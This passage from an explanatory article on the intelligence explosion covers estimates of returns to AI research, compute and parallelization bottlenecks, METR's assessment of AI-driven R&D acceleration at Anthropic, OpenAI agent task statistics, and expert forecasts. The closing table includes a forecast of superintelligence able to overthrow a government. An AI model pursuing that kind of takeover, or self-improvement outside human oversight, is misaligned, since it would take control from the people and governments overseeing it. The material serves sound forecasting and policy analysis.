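| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
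| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

The average time to a singularity for very small ideas is below 19 months because Li and colleagues set an initial growth rate that would double software quality in 4.5 months if it stayed constant. Since growth accelerates during the first doubling, smooth progress completes that doubling in 3.9 months and reaches the singularity after about 16.7 months. If the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, the singularity comes after 19 months.

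The last two columns of the table concern detection. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every idea as it arrives and must decide whether ideas are coming at a constant rate or speeding up, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. The observer also knows the starting rate and exactly how much faster ideas would come if progress were accelerating. With 1 percent ideas, the observer needs 130 of them and still has most of the time left. With doublings, the observer needs nine, and by then progress is already more than ten times as fast as at the start. Someone outside an AI company would see only product releases, papers and patchy records of internal work, so they would probably take longer unless other evidence made up for the missing data.

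Forecasts of the time left until the singularity stay equally imprecise, in relative terms, as it gets closer. With doubling-sized ideas, the average time left is always about 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and the 90 percent range always runs from about 2.1 to 7.1 times. If a government needs twelve months to prepare a response and wants a 95 percent chance of finishing in time, it has to start while software still takes at least 5.6 months to double. The worked example begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so a government that started then would have less than a 95 percent chance of finishing in time.

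The largest uncertainty is the value of *r*. Li and colleagues vary *r* over one published range, from about 0.73 to 2.09, and get a 74 percent chance that it is above 1. If it is, the median wait is about 17 months, but there is a 15 percent chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7 percent chance that it exceeds ten. Values of *r* barely above 1 produce extremely long waits. They present all these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts of AI development.

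They also calculate the effect of moving some of a developer's AI researchers from improving capabilities to other work, such as safety. Moving a constant share only postpones the singularity. With the example's λ, moving half would make it take about 2.6 times as long to arrive. To prevent it, the share would have to keep growing, reaching 47 percent when software was ten times better than at the start and 85 percent when it was a thousand times better.

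### Why nobody takes the infinity literally

Li and colleagues describe an earlier predicted singularity. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve of the same general kind to two thousand years of world population data. The curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed without this happening. The curve had fitted the historical data, but birth rates fell and the relationship behind it changed.

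Ord doubts that anyone working on intelligence explosions expects *A* to become infinite. Chan and colleagues think their equation breaks down at that point, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. The equation could still describe much of the rise, since software might become thousands of times better before those limits had much effect.

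A distant limit can slow progress long before software reaches it. Forethought's model lowers *r* by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. In the worked example, this rule removes the singularity if the limit is 40 doublings (about a trillionfold) above the start. Progress peaks at about six times its starting speed after 12 doublings and 21 months, then slows down, and never reaches the tenfold pace. Forethought warns that this rule could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Using its full model, which also includes the initial jump in speed, it estimates about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten, if people don't pause the work.

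Some measures could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a machine runs between failures, which becomes infinite if the machine stops failing. A widely used measure of AI ability has a similar weakness. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for a system to complete it half the time. If a system never failed at the kinds of task in the test, that length would be infinite, though the system might still be poor at other things.

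Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. At first, human research produces steady exponential growth. AI then shortens the time between generations of AI, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once that time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed, and it levels off as the systems approach some limit. That limit might be the best possible intelligence or a much lower one, set by the available training data or the type of algorithm. Acceleration wouldn't have to last long to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stopped rising, each year would still bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

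## Is the feedback strong enough to overcome diminishing returns?

Researchers can estimate *r*, the returns to research effort, before AI does all the research, because people have been improving AI software for years. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) treats *r* as the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research behind it doubles.

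The paper illustrates the threshold with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress is accelerating. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if each doubling takes at least twice as much research as the one before.

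### The estimates so far

When software quality and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of software quality divided by that of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that each year AI systems become about 2.5 times as efficient at a fixed set of tasks, while research staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these two numbers gives an *r* of 1.07.

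Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for three subfields of AI, measuring research effort by the number of people who publish in each. Chan and colleagues base their worked example on these results. Tadepalli also lists a lower estimate, for computer chess, by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024).

| Software | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
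| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | About 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Efficiency of running AI systems | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |

The ranges are 90 percent intervals for Ho and Whitfill and 95 percent intervals for the others. Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. Language models are also the most relevant case, since the AI systems that do research today are mostly language models.

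Forethought started with a higher best guess, between 1 and 4. It reasoned that estimates like these leave out improvements made after the main training and entirely new abilities, and that each omission might make the estimates too low by a factor of up to two. Those factors are judgements, not measurements. It then lowered its guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past progress happened while compute was growing, and a software explosion would have to happen without that growth.

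Software could still improve dramatically within a year if *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month, each later doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last. Software would become 32 times better in about ten months, before the slowdown became obvious. If *r* is 3 and the first doubling also takes a month, the next three take 19 days, 12 days and less than 8 days.

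Tadepalli also tested how much uncertainty in the data affects the result by running 200,000 simulations with randomly chosen values for six uncertain inputs. Of these, 49 percent led to an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, because the ranges for the inputs only reflect the spread of published evidence.

### Problems with the data

The rate of software progress is the weakest number in these calculations. Tadepalli combines four estimates of it. The highest comes from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a science test, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Used alone, the highest estimate would put *r* at about 1.4, and the lowest at about 0.1.

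That lowest estimate comes from researchers who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for an almost 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain did not depend on model size. The rest came from changes whose benefits depend on scale, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which helps large models enormously but small ones only a little.

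Compute for training leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so much of the apparent progress in software may have depended on that growth. Researchers could also pick the easiest improvements at each new scale, which they could no longer do if compute stopped growing. For both reasons, historical estimates of *r* may be too high for a world with fixed compute.

Research effort is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill's count of authors leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas language-model researchers borrow. This omission doesn't bias the estimate of *r* if both groups grow at the same rate. But if the neighbouring fields grow more slowly, the count overstates the growth of research effort, which makes the estimate too low. Counting a company's staff instead includes people who do no research.

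Chan and colleagues also point out that most estimates of *r* measure how efficiently developers *train* AI systems, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently developers can *run* them. The two may have different returns. Better training can also produce more able AI researchers, and if one genius is worth more than any number of mediocre researchers, counting researchers understates the feedback.

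### Can ideas replace compute?

Even millions of AI researchers would need compute for their experiments. How far they could get without more compute depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between compute and research labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is 2, a 1 percent fall in the price of compute relative to wages leads a company to use about 2 percent more compute per researcher.

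Above 1, the two are substitutes, and careful thinking can make up for missing experiments. Below 1, they are complements, and with a fixed amount of compute even unlimited labour can produce only a limited amount of research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for an explosion on fixed compute:

- If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires *r* to be above 1, as in the standard model.
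- If it is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research spending must be above 1. With a share of one third, *r* would have to be above 3.
- If it is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

They estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In that time, the price of a computation fell steeply compared with wages, and compute took a growing share of spending. If raw compute is what researchers need, the companies were switching to the input that had become cheaper. Under that assumption, the model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that limited compute would not stop an explosion.

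The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each computation became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

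We can't tell from the data which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the model's two inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, with 90 percent of research and development compute going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The first version has better data but fails a check. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should leave the elasticity unchanged, but it falls from 2.58 to about zero.

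Forethought gives two reasons to think researchers could get around the limit. Better algorithms let them run each experiment with less compute, and they can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, neither reason is enough. Better algorithms stretch the compute for experiments and for the leading model equally, so a company can run no more experiments at the leading model's scale than before. Learning from models a thousand times smaller allows a thousand times as many useful experiments, but that is a one-time gain. For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller experiments. They might well do so, since this is itself a research problem, but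 nobody has shown that they can.

### Data, stubborn tasks and slow training

AI developers may also run short of data. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models already generate their own attempts instead and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. Much AI research offers similar feedback, because an AI system can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. Biology offers much less, since the check may be a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

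An acceleration could therefore be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI systems keep getting better at optimising algorithms but not at most economically valuable work, because the data for that work remains scarce. The feedback loop would continue, but people outside the AI companies might notice little change.

Some research tasks may resist automation for a long time. As the previous section explained, an explosion can still happen if the share of work that only people can do shrinks fast enough. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for software and hardware research together, but Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will delay the rest.

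Tadepalli tries to fill this gap with METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses the time people need for METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. Tadepalli credits less than half of this progress to software, but automation still appears fast enough for an explosion in 85 percent of the simulations. Efficiency improves fast enough in only 56 percent, so it is the more likely obstacle.

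This result depends on the assumption that AI can do every task below a certain length. METR's tasks come from software and research work with clear measures of success. Choosing a research direction may stay difficult for AI long after it can easily complete projects that take more time but are better defined.

AI might also improve only part of the software. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute that process needs to zero, the run would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the neglected part limits further gains.

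Long training runs also slow the feedback loop. Forethought suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to save time. With a 30-fold gain, they could train a model in a third of the time, but would then have only a tenfold gain left for making it better. They could also improve existing models without retraining them from scratch. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. This is consistent with Ord's proof that a delay in the loop can rule out a mathematical singularity while leaving growth faster than exponential.

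### How many researchers can work at once?

The standard equation assumes that doubling the research workforce always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether it starts with a thousand researchers or a billion, so enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that adding researchers can't speed up progress without limit. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

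Trammell adds a limit to the equation, which he calls *parallelization technology*. It consists of whatever lets researchers divide up work, do the parts simultaneously and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. The effect on an explosion depends on how quickly this technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the standard result holds.
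- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI software, an explosion still occurs but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

AIs that do research should be much easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, and copies can share code and experiment records immediately. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many can work together usefully. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr, who thought differently, may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

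This weakens the argument from numbers alone. An AI company might be able to run the equivalent of 20 million researchers but might not find useful work for all of them. The limit would matter less if each AI researcher also became more intelligent, since better judgement about which experiments to run speeds up research without adding more researchers.

### The case against an explosion

The best-known evidence of diminishing returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but maintaining that pace eventually took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in agriculture and medicine. Anyone who expects research to speed up by itself is predicting a break from this pattern.

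However, the chip data also show why harder ideas need not prevent an explosion. Effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, over roughly four decades. Chips went through about 21 doublings in that time, so each doubling of effort yielded roughly five doublings of the product. Forethought cites an estimate of about five for AI chips too. Better equipment accounts for part of this, so the returns to labour alone would be lower. But chips never improved explosively mainly because better chips didn't create more chip engineers. AI software that can do research would create more researchers, so we can't infer from past steady growth what would happen after that change.

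The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues more broadly in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that defenders of the hypothesis need much stronger evidence than they have offered for the extraordinary claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Growth would have to keep accelerating for a long time, even as ideas became harder to find and progress met bottlenecks and physical limits. He adds that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear improvements in performance, such as in chess ratings. If intelligence grows in the same way, even explosive growth in software might produce only modest growth in intelligence.

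Thorstad is right about the burden of proof for the strongest version of the claim, since nobody has evidence that *r* would stay above 1 through many orders of magnitude. An intelligence explosion, as this reference uses the term, does not require this. In Chan and colleagues' example, eight or nine doublings of software quality are enough to make progress ten times as fast. Thorstad's point about linear performance also depends partly on the choice of scale, because a linear rise in chess rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The feedback loop depends on how much each step in ability adds to research.

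Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate whether the feedback is strong enough. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. When software becomes three times as efficient, which they assume takes a year, the score rises by about seven points. They assume research effort has been tripling each year to achieve this. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points would have to make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15 percent more productive per point. They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point since AI coding agents appeared, based on what AI companies report about their engineers.

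By this calculation, the feedback is not yet strong enough, though Cunningham and colleagues say it appears to be strengthening. The threshold is very sensitive to its inputs. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, as one estimate they cite suggests, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7 percent and the feedback is already strong enough. But if research effort has grown faster than they assume, the threshold is higher than 15 percent. OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI rose 100-fold in six months, which suggests that effort may have grown faster.

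The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) argue that AI progress has accelerated, but that each further unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimated a model of AI improving itself and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

An explosion is possible even if each improvement takes more research than the last. At the *r* of about 1.4 in Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling of software quality takes around 65 percent more research than the previous one, but progress accelerates because each doubling also doubles the workforce. Rising difficulty is a much stronger argument against an explosion if it mainly means that each improvement needs more compute. Although better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, a company with fixed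 compute would then not have enough for the next improvement.

The sceptics have shown that automation alone doesn't guarantee an explosion, but not that any particular obstacle would stop one. In a METR note (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill similarly concluded that the evidence for each proposed bottleneck is not overwhelming and that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

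### Experiments that would narrow the range

Better measurement of AI efficiency would reduce the uncertainty most. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing how fast AI systems are becoming more efficient would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24 percent. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth. Researchers would also have to test the same innovations in models of several sizes to find out how much of the efficiency gain depends on growing compute.

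Settling the dispute over compute requires a different kind of experiment. Cunningham and colleagues propose that an AI company give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. If doubling a team's researchers helped almost as much as doubling both its researchers and its compute, ideas could largely replace experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's first version would look right. If extra researchers achieved almost nothing without extra compute, the second version would look right.

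Such an experiment would be expensive, but a company could make it cheaper by varying the amount of AI labour instead of moving people between teams. It could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both, which would be cheaper still. Their answers would be guesses, but better informed than those of outsiders.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work would be the current limit on parallel research. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that limit can rise. Because every group would start from the same place, researchers could separate the effect of duplicated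 work from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which historical data mix together.

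## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Staff from METR, an outside group, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out whether progress there had accelerated and how much of the acceleration came from AI. They published their findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

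Beforehand, METR expected no clear acceleration. It thought other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to produce one, because of diminishing returns and because AI progress depends on growing compute.

### How METR measured the speed-up

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models; data on training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents; and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to passages that thezvi quotes. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, the AI news site Bot Mutiny reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

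The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues used. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks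 less than its competitors do.

Unreleased models make a large difference to the result. METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published earlier with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR's includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. thezvi notes that one could argue from the public models alone that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. The newer models make a lasting change of pace more plausible.

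### How much of it comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, but thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff did not agree on AI's share.

Taken literally, these figures mean that AI has raised the pace of progress by about two thirds. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the original. If the pace has only reached 1.3 times the original, the same share means that AI has raised it by about 23 percent.

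AI mostly helps by making it faster to try things. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more. People still direct the work. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff described "signs of life".

Some sceptics think Anthropic's progress comes from spending on compute, which has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. OpenAI employee Dean Ball mentions this objection in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. METR's finding addresses only part of the objection, because an AI company also needs compute for experiments and for running the AI agents that help its researchers. If Anthropic got most of its extra AI labour by buying more chips, it would have to keep buying them to sustain the faster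 pace.

METR also looked for the kinds of obstacles that economists disagree about, including limits on algorithms, data and compute for training and experiments. It found no evidence of a significant obstacle that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. However, its understanding of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

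### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. As a result, other researchers can't use METR's work to settle the dispute over experiments and compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

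The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, as METR itself complains, so how it handles conflicts of interest matters more than usual. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work.

Two other weaknesses could make the speed-up look too large. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster at these than at open-ended work. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025. If its normal pace was 25 percent higher than METR's baseline, the estimated speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated how much new models can do in practice.

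The assessment also showed how late public information can arrive. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said its research had sped up significantly, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version added that more than twofold was plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A government that relied on the public version would have learned of this almost four months late.

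### What AI systems complete without help

OpenAI has also published figures on how often its agents finish research tasks. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September, OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. The comparison depends on how OpenAI counts a day of output, and a day spent on minor tasks may contribute little to the next model.

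The success rates are easier to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report, groups tasks by how long they would take a person. The agents completed 86 percent of tasks under 15 minutes without help, a figure that the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam highlights in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* According to The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

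OpenAI also reports that its agents have improved at longer, more complex tasks and now do more troubleshooting and monitoring of research runs. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But researchers also had more compute by then, as The Rundown AI points out, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from agents.

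Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, so the success rates don't apply to all of OpenAI's research. The time saved at a given success rate also depends heavily on how quickly someone can spot the failures.

Anthropic has published a graph of AI's role in the company's research. According to Naam, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of the research and development tasks in the graph but completes none of them fully autonomously. This is good evidence that Anthropic's researchers use AI for nearly everything, but much weaker evidence of faster progress, since a company could use AI that widely and still take just as long to develop its next model.

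### Why feeling faster is weak evidence

People can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. METR (2025) had experienced open-source developers work on real tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

The AI tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the trial is poor evidence of how AI affects programmers now. METR (2026) repeated it with newer tools and found some sign of a speed-up, but the data had serious problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably measure the time of developers who ran several agents at once. It believes developers had probably become faster by early 2026 but can't tell by how much. The first trial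 still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down.

Anthropic staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Staff answered by clicking on emoji, and METR treated the results as very weak evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised a more formal Anthropic survey for its small sample, its question framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

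Even if the staff were right, the company would not progress 12 times as fast. If a project's time is split evenly between a researcher's own work and waiting for training runs, and AI makes only the researcher's work 12 times as fast, the project takes 54 percent as long as before, a speedup of 1.85 times. A twelvefold gain for researchers is therefore consistent with a roughly twofold gain for the company, although this doesn't make the polls accurate.

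Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions but has its own problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied standard economic models to the eightfold rise. He argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the models all imply that a researcher's total output has more than doubled. Others at METR disagree, and his assumption about the code is a large one because AI can easily write more lines than a task needs.

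*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests a stricter reading of such claims. On this reading, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if all its technical staff could do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely for Mythos.

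### Naam's objections

Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but in September 2026 he argued that no explosion was near. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation implies a much smaller gap, of less than a factor of two. The result evidently depends heavily on the method, and neither estimate deserves much confidence.

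Naam relies heavily on the difference between benchmarks and real research. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos could complete, with 80 percent reliability, coding tasks that take people three hours, and Naam extrapolates that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do the same for tasks of about four hours. But in OpenAI's own research, agents reached 80 percent reliability only on tasks of about 15 minutes, a sixteenth as long. Naam admits that the two sets of tasks differ, but METR saw a similar gap in 2025, when an AI agent's code for real software projects often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a human review.

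This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat benchmark results as descriptions of a laboratory's daily work, but a weaker reason to expect the gap to last. OpenAI reports better results on longer tasks, although Naam notes that OpenAI's July figures were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year. Tadepalli's model also illustrates that AI can speed up its own development without being fully autonomous.

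Naam also expects each gain in AI ability to produce a smaller speed-up than the last, while the compute and money required rise exponentially. METR's failure to find strong diminishing returns at Anthropic is evidence against the claim about shrinking speed-ups, at least for the coming year. It does little to answer the claim about rising resource needs, since Anthropic's spending has grown enormously. In a later post, Naam argued that large groups of agents are less effective than many people believe, which fits Trammell's point about the limits of parallel work.

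Naam also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. METR's findings have weakened this objection more than his others. He wrote before METR published them and used data from public models, while the evidence for a lasting acceleration comes largely from models that the public has never used. METR's figure for all developers is lower, at 1.4, so it is still somewhat uncertain whether the industry as a whole is accelerating.

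Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* contrasts Naam's view with the opposing view of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of math that AI suddenly became good at, because both contain many fairly easy discoveries that a very persistent worker could make. He expects AI to improve at research just as abruptly. Naam agrees that AI can become superhuman wherever a machine can check the answers, including in parts of computer science. So the two mainly disagree about how much of AI research a machine can check.

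### A one-off speed-up or a self-sustaining one

AI can make research faster without starting an explosion. If a new tool doubles every researcher's output and then never improves, progress speeds up once, and it slows down again if new ideas keep getting harder to find and nobody adds more researchers. Forethought treats whether a speed-up sustains itself as a separate question, and the answer depends on whether *r* is above 1.

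On an index like the one METR used, the possibilities look quite different over several years. Suppose scores had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 20:

- After a single jump, the next two years bring 10 points each.
- After a lasting but one-off change of pace, they bring 20 points each.
- If progress feeds itself, they bring more than 20 points, then more again, even though the company adds people and chips no faster than before.

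Cunningham and colleagues convert a steady rise on this index into a steady percentage gain in software efficiency. The second pattern, which fits METR's data best, is therefore still exponential growth, but at a higher rate. However, the data cover only one year, and the first year of a self-sustaining acceleration could look the same.

Some evidence hints at the third pattern. METR thinks AI's contribution at Anthropic has grown over time, and the recent rise in some growth rates is what a strengthening loop would produce. But Anthropic was also hiring and buying compute during that year. More staff and compute could raise growth rates even if *r* were well below 1, so METR's results cannot establish that the loop would keep accelerating without them.

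## How likely do researchers think it is?

Because the measurements are inconclusive, any estimate of the probability has to rely on judgement. Researchers have published many such estimates. They look very inconsistent, partly because they concern different events, and few concern a technological singularity in Vinge's sense.

Some of the boldest forecasts come from people with ties to AI companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his in *Automating AI Research* in May 2026. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke only for himself in the lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). His odds come from a summary by Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest view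 of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, provides the widest range of opinion. Its members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May.

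| Forecast | Event | Probability | Stated assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | An AI system that could plausibly build its own successor without people, by the end of 2028 | At least 60% | None |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work, before 2028 | 35 to 65% | Nobody deliberately slows AI down |
| Christiano, quoted by thezvi, November 2026 | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, within a year | About 33% | Nobody slows AI down |
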